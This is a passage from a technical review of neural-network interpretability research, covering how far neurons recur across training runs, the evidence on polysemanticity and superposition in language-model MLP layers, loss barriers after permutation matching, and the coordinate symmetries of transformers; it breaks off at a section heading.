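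Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the measurement on five small GPT-2 models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. A quarter of the way through training, 4.74% of neurons already had an excess correlation above 0.5, and this rose to 5.71% by three-quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% did.

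The five models appear to be the same publicly released ones that Gurnee and colleagues used, so this replication confirms the calculation more than it tests new training runs. Neither study covers large models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share of universal neurons may fall with model size, because it was over three times as high in their small GPT-2 as in their medium one. But Pythia-160M is also small, and its share was as low as the medium GPT-2's.

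### What changes the reported fraction

The share of neurons that count as matched depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan and colleagues found that 11.33% of neurons passed at an excess of 0.4, but only 2.41% at 0.6. The data show no natural cutoff at either value.

We can use the 1/√n rule from the previous section, for a neuron that mixes n features equally, to estimate which neurons each threshold accepts. A threshold of 0.5 accepts a neuron that mixes three features, 0.7 accepts one that mixes two, and anything above 0.71 accepts only a neuron dominated by a single feature. Many of the 83% of first-layer neurons that passed at 0.5 may therefore not carry the same single feature as their partner.

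Rare spikes that two neurons share can make them look like a match even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose two neurons respond independently to ordinary text, each with a standard deviation of 1, but both jump by 100 on the same one token in a thousand. Their correlation is 0.91. Language models do contain such spikes. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. de Varda and colleagues left the first token out of their comparison of residual coordinates because its activations were often orders of magnitude larger and inflated the scores. A rotated baseline corrects for part of the inflation, since the rotated neurons spike on the same token.

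Many-to-one matching raises the count further. If one model has 105 neurons for the start of a text and another has 60, letting several neurons share a counterpart could match all 105, while one-to-one matching could match at most 60. In either case the neurons may represent a single shared feature, so the number of universal neurons is not a count of shared features. However, few of the near-duplicates in GPT-2 have nearly identical weights, and Gurnee and colleagues think they may respond similarly to common inputs but differently to rarer ones.

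The two studies also averaged differently. Gurnee and colleagues required a neuron's average excess over four models to pass the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues counted matches separately for each pair of models and then averaged the percentages. A neuron with an excess of 0.6 in one model and 0.35 in the other three fails the first test, but counts as universal in one of the four pairs under the second. This may explain some of the difference between 4.16% and 5.71% for small GPT-2 models.

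A simple percentage counts every neuron equally, but universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so they may account for a larger share of the computation than of the neurons. Nandan and colleagues tested this by setting neurons' outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. If the second result is right, a small GPT-2 can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons and still make nearly the same predictions. That would be surprising enough to need an independent check before anyone relies on it.

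### Axes that matter without recurring

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that neurons in hidden layers are not arbitrary axes, even though the neurons in their networks recurred poorly between training runs. These low percentages are therefore not evidence that hidden neurons are arbitrary.

Their measure, permutation correlation, is essentially the one-to-one matching score from the previous section, averaged over a network's layers. They trained pairs of ResNet20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, at widths from the standard one to 32 times that. As width grew, the score stayed almost constant and far below 1, but the loss barrier between the networks fell, whether or not they permuted the neurons. A low barrier between wide networks is therefore poor evidence that their neurons match.

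Two untrained networks had a higher permutation correlation than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest. One reason is that every neuron in an untrained layer has weights drawn from the same random distribution, and a wide layer contains so many draws that most neurons have a close match in the other network. Wang and colleagues gave the same explanation for some similarity they saw between untrained networks. Training then makes the two sets of neurons less similar. A moderate matching score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that two networks have learned the same things. A study needs both an untrained pair, to measure how much similarity exists before learning, and a random rotation, to measure how much would remain if the axes were arbitrary.

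To test whether the axes matter within a single network, Brown and colleagues took a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 with 92% accuracy. They multiplied the first layer's outputs by a random orthogonal matrix before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They then repeated this for each following layer in turn, keeping the earlier ones frozen. The error rose sharply, about as much as when the frozen layers had untrained random weights. If the axes were arbitrary, the later layers could have learned to undo each rotation. Rotating and freezing just one layer also raised the error, and the increase was larger for deeper layers.

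Neuron axes can matter within a network without recurring in another, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has to copy two numbers, x₁ and x₂, through four ReLU neurons. Network A's neurons receive x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂, and the next layer recovers x₁ as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), and x₂ in the same way. Network B's neurons receive u, −u, v and −v, where u is 0.71(x₁ + x₂) and v is 0.71(x₁ − x₂). Its next layer recovers u and v, then computes x₁ as 0.71(u + v) and x₂ as 0.71(u − v). Both networks copy the numbers exactly, but if the inputs are independent Gaussian values, even the best one-to-one matching pairs neurons whose outputs have a correlation of only 0.64.

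Rotating the inputs to A's first two neurons by 45 degrees changes them from x₁ and −x₁ to 1.41x₁ and 0. ReLU then turns every negative x₁ into zero, so later layers can't distinguish x₁ = −1 from x₁ = −2, however long they train. Network A depends on its axes, but training could just as well have produced B, or a network at any angle between the two. Most rotations of a hidden layer destroy information, though there can still be many arrangements that work. The retraining experiment therefore shows that not every basis works, but it can't rule out other good bases, because a random rotation is very unlikely to land on one.

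Elhage and colleagues similarly note that an activation function encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. Tasks also differ in how much they narrow the choice of axes. Copying two numbers leaves the angle completely free, but *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that the constraints of hard tasks make particular axes emerge in different networks.

Neurons in two networks also match better when the networks share their early layers. Brown and colleagues trained a network, froze its first blocks, and trained a second network on top of them with new random weights in the remaining layers. In both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, sharing only two blocks raised the permutation correlation significantly. A purely linear residual stream that carries the early layers' axes forward does not seem to be the cause, because the results hardly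 changed when the researchers removed the nonlinearities that act on the stream in a ResNet-20. Much of the mismatch between separate runs appears to begin in the first few layers.

### Comparing the native axes with rotated ones

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question without a threshold. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the full study in 2026. The test builds on the gradual rotation that Khosla and Williams used, and adds separate data for scoring and a comparison with the best rotation.

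de Varda and colleagues, who applied the test to language models, describe the procedure in detail. For each neuron in the target network, they find the neuron in the source network with the highest absolute correlation on one set of inputs. They then fix these pairs and compute their correlations on inputs that played no part in the choice. This matters because the highest of several hundred noisy correlations is partly luck, and the luck does not carry over to new inputs. Several target neurons may share a source neuron, so the two networks can differ in width.

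Any rotation of a high-dimensional space turns a set of separate planes, each by its own angle. Turning every plane by a tenth of its angle gives a tenth of the rotation, so the axes can move gradually from their native position to a random one. If the score falls as the axes move, that is evidence, as in the earlier test, that the two networks agree on their axes.

The final step is to search for the rotation with the highest score and use that score as an upper reference point. If the native axes score as high as the best rotation, no orthogonal change of axes would improve the match. If they score far below it, the networks share structure along other directions. De Varda and colleagues search by gradient descent, starting from the native axes, and score the result on held-out inputs. Such a search can stop at a local optimum near its starting point, so the highest possible score may be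 above the estimate, which would make the native axes look closer to the best rotation than they are.

Khosla and colleagues found that axes were consistent between deep networks trained on natural images and sounds, even when the networks had different architectures and training objectives. The axes were also consistent between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. The researchers also found that these axes had practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring for later stages. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes of the convolutional networks come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do.

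This is compatible with the low permutation correlations that Brown and colleagues measured, because two networks can match better on their native axes than on rotated ones and still be far from having the same neurons.

The rotation test also averages over all neurons, so it cannot show how many of them recur. Suppose 10% of neurons have a correlation of 0.9 with their match, the rest have 0.2, and a random rotation leaves every neuron at 0.2. The average falls from 0.27 to 0.20, just as it would if every neuron had started at 0.27. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the distribution of correlations across neurons before and after rotation.

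## How far hidden-layer neurons in language models mix features

Permutation matching misses shared features only to the extent that neurons mix them. If almost every hidden-layer neuron in a language model carried one feature, the 1/√n limit on the matching score would hardly matter for MLP layers. Interpretability researchers have mostly assumed that neurons mix features heavily. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) restate this view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, where they describe neurons as polysemantic, with each one contributing to several features depending on the context. Several studies challenged this view in autumn 2026.

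### Two poles per neuron

Most of the models in this dispute use gated MLPs, unlike GPT-2. In a gated MLP, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x, g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x, and its activation is a = σ(g)u, where σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Because u can have either sign, the activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Researchers call the positive and negative sides the neuron's poles and often count them separately. The neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so its two poles push the stream in opposite directions.

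Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that when the activation is large, the neuron behaves roughly like the product gu. It is most positive for inputs along w_up + w_gate and most negative for inputs along w_gate − w_up. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so the positive and negative poles can respond to quite different inputs.

### Does each pole have one job?

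In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and attributes most apparent mixing to the way neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might call the combination arbitrary.

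The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the best-known early examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons wasn't what made that layer hard to interpret, though the same may not be true of language models.

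The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata offers the number only as a rough guide. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch.

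A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests mixing more directly. For neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped these circuits into "modes", so two inputs that look unrelated to a reader can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect.

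Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Researchers can easily miss a rare mode if their test text seldom triggers it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that claims like these depend on which prompts researchers use.

The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Simulating the neuron token by token is harder. In the high-activation range, the simulations achieved 73% of the maximum possible repair of the damage caused by removing the neuron.

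Both Goodfire works concentrate on strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these with the full range of activations by measuring how distinguishable the inputs that activate each unit are. They tested neurons against the features of a transcoder, a wider and sparser substitute for an MLP layer that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but when the examples came from the full range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the transcoder features' scores.

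This gap affects matching because a correlation uses every activation. For example, a neuron might rise by 10 for one feature, present on one token in a thousand, and otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 from unrelated background. Its strongest activations would reflect that one feature. If a neuron in a second training run responded to the feature in the same way but had an independent background, the two would correlate at only 0.09, because the background supplies most of the variance. Heavy mixing among weak activations can therefore hide a match between two neurons that are easy to interpret from their strongest activations.

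### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues also measured how much weak activations affect the model's predictions. Their mixture-of-experts model splits each MLP layer into many small MLPs, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so weak activations evidently matter little to the predictions, which supports the decision to study strong ones.

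But this result is weak evidence of how many features each neuron carries. A neuron that is kept on 7.8% of tokens could carry 78 unrelated features, if each is present on one token in a thousand and no two occur together. Superposition also works best when features are sparse, so sparse activity is compatible with either view.

The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose less in the other families, by as little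 as 1.4-fold in Granite.

These counts suggest that tracing a large model's prediction by hand would be difficult, but they are weaker evidence about how much its neurons mix features. The count would rise if a larger model represented more features on each token, each with its own neuron, or if it spread each feature over more neurons. The budget is also tighter for larger models, since 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller amount.

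The reply criticizes the original figure of 7.8% because Tigges and colleagues left the Qwen model's shared expert, which is active on every token, untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai finds that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry has little chance to respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

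### Circuits built from neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), examines how many neurons a particular task needs. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one. They left the top-ranked neurons unchanged and set the rest to their average activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it.

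Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, whose coordinates are those of the residual stream, and found neurons much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the layer's final matrix multiplication, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the activation function gives the hidden layer a privileged basis, which the output lacks. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

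This is strong evidence that hidden neurons are useful axes for describing a computation. It doesn't show that each neuron represents only one feature, because the test covers only the task's own sentences. A neuron that responds to plural subjects in those sentences and to chemical formulas in other text would still be in the circuit.

### What neurons add to the residual stream

Most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons concerns what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

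One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the last of the four Gospels. Activation matching compares only how neurons respond to inputs, so it misses that the output is the same in both. If another training run used a separate neuron for each John, and the two cases contributed equal variance, each neuron would correlate with the combined one at only 0.71. Comparing outgoing weights might reveal the shared output, but those weights are expressed in residual coordinates, which need not correspond between runs.

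### Features without a neuron of their own

A language model can have neurons that each respond to a single feature while other features have no dedicated neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, testing 1,500 phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero in dense models but reached 20.1% in a mixture-of-experts model. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons and had no neuron dedicated to "red". Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly.

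Permutation matching would miss features like these. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that the model itself may not use them, because a transcoder can learn directions that improve its reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior. They also found that in the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, more than half of all transcoder activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron, while almost none did in the early layers.

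*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect little superposition in the hidden layer. The residual stream is much narrower, so it has more need for compression. If the hidden layers were compressed as well, interference from both would produce too much noise, and the extra features would probably not be worth the error correction they required. Linsefors also cites VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active MLP components than there were neurons.

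The argument applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity does not require superposition anywhere. It supports Cammarata's view of MLP neurons and matches the standard view of the residual stream. However, having fewer components than neurons does not guarantee that each component has its own neuron, because the components could still be rotated away from the neuron axes, as in the earlier 45-degree example.

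### Readable neurons without partners

None of these results comes from matching neurons between separately trained language models. Tigges and colleagues studied one model, and inneratom-ai counted neurons in many models without pairing them. Cammarata trained image classifiers over a 300-fold range of sizes to see whether they stayed readable, rather than to match their neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its original in the base model, which is possible only because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the base model. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder with different seeds but kept the same language model.

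Arora and colleagues came closest to matching neurons across language models. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that earlier researchers had found among learned features in a different model, including groups for Texas and for saying a capital. The two models may well take similar steps, but the comparison covers only one example, and it matches topics that people named rather than individual neurons.

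Therefore, 90% of neurons can be readable even if only 1–5% recur across runs, the share Gurnee and colleagues measured in GPT-2. The two figures also come from different kinds of neuron, since GPT-2's neurons have no gate and no strong negative pole.

Two networks can divide the same subject matter differently even when all their neurons are easy to interpret. In Cammarata's smaller image classifiers, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger classifiers had separate neurons for specific cars. If two training runs of the same size divided cars differently, one might have a single neuron for all cars where the other had four neurons for different kinds. A person could easily describe all five neurons, but if the four kinds are uncorrelated and vary equally, the general neuron correlates with each specific one at only 0.5.

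Gated neurons can fail to match even when both runs have the same features and each pole responds to only one of them. One run might put feature A on a neuron's positive pole and B on its negative pole, while another pairs A with C. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the two neurons correlate at 0.5. Comparing only their positive activations would bring the correlation close to 1, provided that the features rarely occur together. Matching poles instead of whole neurons would recover correspondences that the usual method misses in gated models.

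## Network width, superposition and the loss barrier left after permutation

Widening a network usually lowers the loss barrier that remains after permutation. Superposition could explain this, though several other explanations also fit the trend, and some fit it better. A wide layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so two training runs might differ only in neuron order. In a narrow layer, features have to share neurons, and each run may combine them differently. If superposition were the main reason for the trend, the barrier would indicate how many shared features permutation matching misses.

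### Barriers at different widths

Entezari and colleagues first measured barriers, as increases in error rate, between separately trained image classifiers without permuting them. In MLPs with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 neurons, the barrier rose with width, peaked at about the size needed to fit the training data, and then fell. At 1,024 neurons it was 0.02 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. In two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, it was about 0.90 on CIFAR-10, so the averaged networks did no better than guessing among the ten classes. Widening the deep networks did not lower the barrier.

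They then searched for good permutations with simulated annealing, which tries random reorderings and keeps those that lower the barrier. On MNIST, this removed the barrier for MLPs with one hidden layer at every width, and for MLPs with two or four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. In VGG and ResNet networks, the search found no permutation that lowered the barrier.

Ainsworth and colleagues got further with their faster matching methods. At standard width, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 still had a barrier on CIFAR-10 after permutation. The barrier fell to zero as the networks widened, though ResNet-20 needed 32 times its standard width. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, permutation lowered the barrier by 67%. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) similarly reports permutations that removed the barrier in wide enough networks but none that did in narrower ones.

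Ainsworth and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the failure in thin networks. Their search may have missed a good permutation, or the networks may be related by something other than a permutation, such as a general linear map between their activations. The second possibility would include networks whose features are rotated or packed differently.

Later work confirms that barriers fall as networks get wider. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* found the same trend when three networks are averaged. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) still found large barriers after permutation in ResNet-20 at one and two times the standard width.

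### What superposition does to an averaged network

In the earlier example of two networks that each represent six features with three neurons, a neuron carrying features (1, 2) can be matched with one carrying (2, 3). Averaging the two gives a neuron that responds to feature 2 at its original strength and to features 1 and 3 at half strength. This neuron mixes three features instead of two, so later layers receive more interference, even though both networks represent the same features. With six neurons per network, each feature could have its own neuron in both networks, and some permutation would then align them exactly.

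If widening worked in this way, matched neurons should correlate better in wider networks. But Brown and colleagues found that this correlation stayed almost constant in ResNet-20 while the barrier fell. This is the best available evidence against superposition as the main reason, though it comes from one architecture and one dataset, and an average over all neurons could hide better matches among the few that matter most. Wider networks might also use their extra neurons to represent more features, in which case superposition need not have decreased and would not explain the lower barrier.

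### Averaging shrinks the activations

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that much of the barrier has a simpler cause. Let X₁ and X₂ be the inputs to the activation function of two matched neurons, with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. In the first hidden layer, the corresponding neuron of the averaged network computes exactly (X₁ + X₂)/2, whose variance is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

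Averaging two identical neurons preserves their variance, but matched neurons typically correlate at about 0.4, so averaging them leaves only 70% of it. If every layer lost another 30%, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but measurements show the same decline. In an averaged MLP with 35 layers, the variance was close to zero by the end, and in VGG and ResNet-50 it fell more than tenfold. The last layers then respond almost identically to every image, so the network can no longer tell them apart.

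REPAIR, a correction by Jordan and colleagues, rescales and shifts each neuron's activations in the averaged network so that their mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised the averaged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the originals. The correction did not change the pairing of neurons, so most of that barrier came from the scale of the activations.

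The barrier also depends on the type of normalization layer. LayerNorm recomputes the scale of the activations for each input, which partly prevents the collapse, while BatchNorm applies fixed statistics once training ends. In ResNet-20 at eight times the standard width, averaged networks with LayerNorm reached 90.3% accuracy without REPAIR, while those with BatchNorm reached only 32.3%. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced BatchNorm with LayerNorm. According to Jordan and colleagues, this is why Ainsworth's group reached zero barriers when earlier work on standard ResNets had not.

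Variance collapse is compatible with superposition. A neuron carrying features 1 and 2 and a neuron carrying features 2 and 3 correlate at 0.5, so averaging them removes 25% of the variance. REPAIR can restore their scale but can't separate the three features. But two neurons can also correlate poorly because one network has a feature that the other lacks, which would cause the same loss of variance.

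Variance collapse also does not explain why wider networks have lower barriers. If the correlation between matched neurons stays the same as networks widen, each layer should lose about the same share of its variance at any width. Width also still helps after the collapse is corrected. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, doubling the width lowered the corrected barrier from 20.1 to 12.9 percentage points of error.

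### More neurons to choose from

A wider layer also has more candidates for each match, as in the untrained networks discussed earlier. Entezari and colleagues use this idea to prove a theorem about random networks with one hidden layer. For d inputs and h hidden neurons, some permutation brings the averaged network's output to within about h^(−1/(2d+4)) of the average of the two original networks' outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

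That bound shrinks very slowly because samples fill a high-dimensional space very thinly. With only ten inputs, the exponent is −1/24, so halving the bound takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many neurons. In *Proving linear mode connectivity of neural networks via optimal transport*, Ferbach and colleagues (2024) approach this kind of problem with optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

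Training can make the task much easier. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) studies two-layer networks trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. For large widths m, the barrier after permutation shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/2), whatever the input dimension, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. At smaller widths, the barrier follows a double-descent curve, falling, rising and then falling again, whereas the simple superposition account would predict a steady decline.

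*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* trained two networks, found a permutation that made them similar, and applied it to their initial weights. In wide networks, the loss barrier was already small at initialization and remained small throughout training. This is some evidence that wide layers contain good counterparts from the start. A neuron's eventual partner may therefore depend partly on its random starting weights.

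But denser sampling should also raise the correlation between matched neurons, so the flat correlations that Brown and colleagues found are evidence against this explanation too. It may still be correct for much wider networks, or for simpler tasks where neurons vary in fewer ways.

### Wide networks that merge without matching

Brown and colleagues suggest that wide networks are simply more robust to noise. When they averaged a trained network with a random one that had the same weight norms, wider networks lost less accuracy. If a wide network can tolerate random weights, it may also tolerate those of another trained network, whether or not the two networks' neurons correspond.

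In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks with and without permuting them first. The table gives the accuracy lost at the midpoint, in percentage points.

| Network | Dataset | Width | Loss without permutation | Loss with permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MLP | Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
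| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The results varied a lot between pairs of networks, so they are weak evidence that permutation matching does harm. But matching was clearly unnecessary for a small loss barrier, since even shuffling the neurons at random before averaging left accuracy high.

Suppose, for example, that networks A and B each have four hidden neurons, but A uses only the first two and B only the last two, and all their other weights are zero. Averaging the networks halves every weight. Each network's signal then passes through two halved layers without mixing with the other's, so the output is (f_A + f_B)/4, where f_A and f_B are the original outputs. This is half the average of the two outputs, so the averaged network predicts the same class as an ensemble of A and B.

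Ito and colleagues found that most neurons in wide networks barely respond to any input, and that the active ones overlap little between runs. Each network's weights also map the other's activations to nearly zero. Averaging two networks with L layers therefore shrinks the output by a factor of about 2^L, which raises the loss without changing the predicted class. When the researchers rescaled the final outputs before measuring the loss, the loss barrier came close to zero.

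The effect depends on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. When Ito and colleagues reduced it from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. Kiss and colleagues trained with the weaker penalty, and permutation did matter in their networks. In pairs of ResNet-20 models at 16 times the standard width, they moved each model's weights 10% of the way towards its partner's. Test accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points when they permuted the partner first, and fell by 0.07 when they did not. The differences are small, but they are averages over 50 pairs, and moving in a random direction gave no gain.

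Permutation finds a useful correspondence in some wide networks, but the gain from mixing doesn't seem to come from anything specific to the partner. Mixing corrected the classification of about 60 test images. The partner had already classified 41 of these correctly, and an unrelated third network had classified 39 correctly.

### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Two neurons can also be interchangeable on the inputs a network receives without being interchangeable in general. Suppose two entries of the input are always equal, as neighbouring pixels nearly are. A neuron that reads only the first entry and one that reads only the second always respond identically, so averaging them does no harm. But their incoming weights are at right angles, so matching by weights might pair each with a worse partner, which could leave an unnecessary barrier.

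Bürgin and colleagues study such symmetries in networks built to have no exact permutation symmetry. In one design, each neuron can adjust only some of its incoming weights. The rest are fixed at values that differ between neurons but are the same in every run. When the fixed values were all zero, the barrier between separate runs stayed high until the researchers permuted the neurons, much as in ordinary networks. One reason is that when a neuron does not receive an input, it can often recover that input from correlated ones that it does receive. Large fixed values gave neurons more consistent roles across runs and lowered the barrier without any permutation.

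How easily neurons can be told apart depends strongly on the number of dimensions in which the data vary. For m neurons and k-dimensional data, Bürgin and colleagues show that the smallest gap between two neurons' fixed parts, as seen on the data, is at least of order √k · m^(−2/k). With 64 neurons, this expression is about 0.02 for k = 2 and 4.4 for k = 32. So when the data have few dimensions, some neurons are almost interchangeable, and their roles can differ between runs. In an experiment with 64 neurons and large fixed weights, averaging two runs without permuting them lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8 and 6.1 for k = 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

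The same crowding could help explain the effect of width. As an ordinary layer widens, more of its neurons become nearly interchangeable on the data, so more permutations should work almost equally well, even if each neuron represents as many features as before. Bürgin and colleagues did not test this.

### A test at fixed width

None of these studies varied superposition at a fixed width and measured the barrier after permutation. Zhan and colleagues come closest because they use a teacher network, which makes the target known. But they varied the width of the learning network and studied how sparse its solutions were, not how rarely features occur. Bürgin and colleagues held the width fixed, but their fixed weights gave the neurons different roles from the start, and they did not permute the networks when they varied the data's dimension.

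If superposition causes the remaining barrier, then in such a test, with the number of neurons fixed, the barrier should be low while every feature can have its own neuron and rise once the network represents more features than it has neurons. Making features rarer should also raise it, because networks then pack more features into the same space, as Elhage and colleagues saw in their toy models. Rarity is the better variable to change, because adding features also gives each neuron more incoming weights, which makes closely matching neurons harder to find even without superposition.

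Toy networks like those of Longon and colleagues would suit this test because their features are known. Researchers could train pairs from different seeds at several levels of sparsity, permute and average them, apply REPAIR, and measure the barrier. The hidden neurons need an activation function, since without one a rotated solution works equally well and permutation can fail even without superposition. Rarer features also lower the loss, so the barrier should be divided by the loss of a network that gives the same output for every input. Sparsity also affects which features a network represents, so the comparison should use pairs that represent the same features. With 8 hidden neurons, a computer can try all 40,320 orderings, which rules out a failed search as the reason for a barrier.

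If the barrier rose with sparsity under these conditions, that would be good evidence that superposition can cause it. This would not settle whether superposition explains the barriers in image classifiers, because their true features are unknown.

### What a barrier reveals about features

A barrier of zero does not prove that two networks have matching features. In the ensemble example, network A could recognize objects by shape and network B by colour, and the averaged network would still work.

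Two networks that compute the same function can have a low barrier between them without closely matched neurons. In the earlier example of two networks that copy two numbers with their axes 45 degrees apart, the best-matched neurons correlate at only 0.64. Averaging the matched networks turns each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to the halfway angle and shortens both to 0.92 of their original length. The averaged network therefore outputs 0.92², or about 0.85, times the correct values for every input, and rescaling the output makes it exact.

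A high barrier also doesn't prove that the features differ. Variance collapse can produce one even when neurons are moderately well matched, and so can a search that misses a good permutation. Entezari and colleagues compared pairs of separately trained networks with pairs made by shuffling the neurons of a single network. In VGG and ResNet networks, simulated annealing could not lower the barrier for either kind of pair, even though a perfect permutation always exists for a shuffled pair.

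Across more than 3,000 trained networks, real and shuffled pairs had similar barriers, which Entezari and colleagues take as support for their conjecture. The support is weak where the search fails on both kinds of pair, because two networks with nothing in common could also have a high barrier that the search fails to lower. Better algorithms have since found permutations that annealing missed, but Ainsworth and colleagues point out that a network of realistic width has far too many permutations for anyone to prove that none would work.

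## Which changes of coordinates leave a transformer unchanged

Permutation matching searches over reorderings because they are nearly the only exact symmetries of an ordinary MLP. A transformer has many more, some of them continuous. Two transformers can therefore compute exactly the same function even though no reordering of their coordinates makes their weights match.

In each of these symmetries, one weight matrix applies a change of coordinates and a later one undoes it. The operations between the two matrices determine which changes the later matrix can undo.

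### MLP layers

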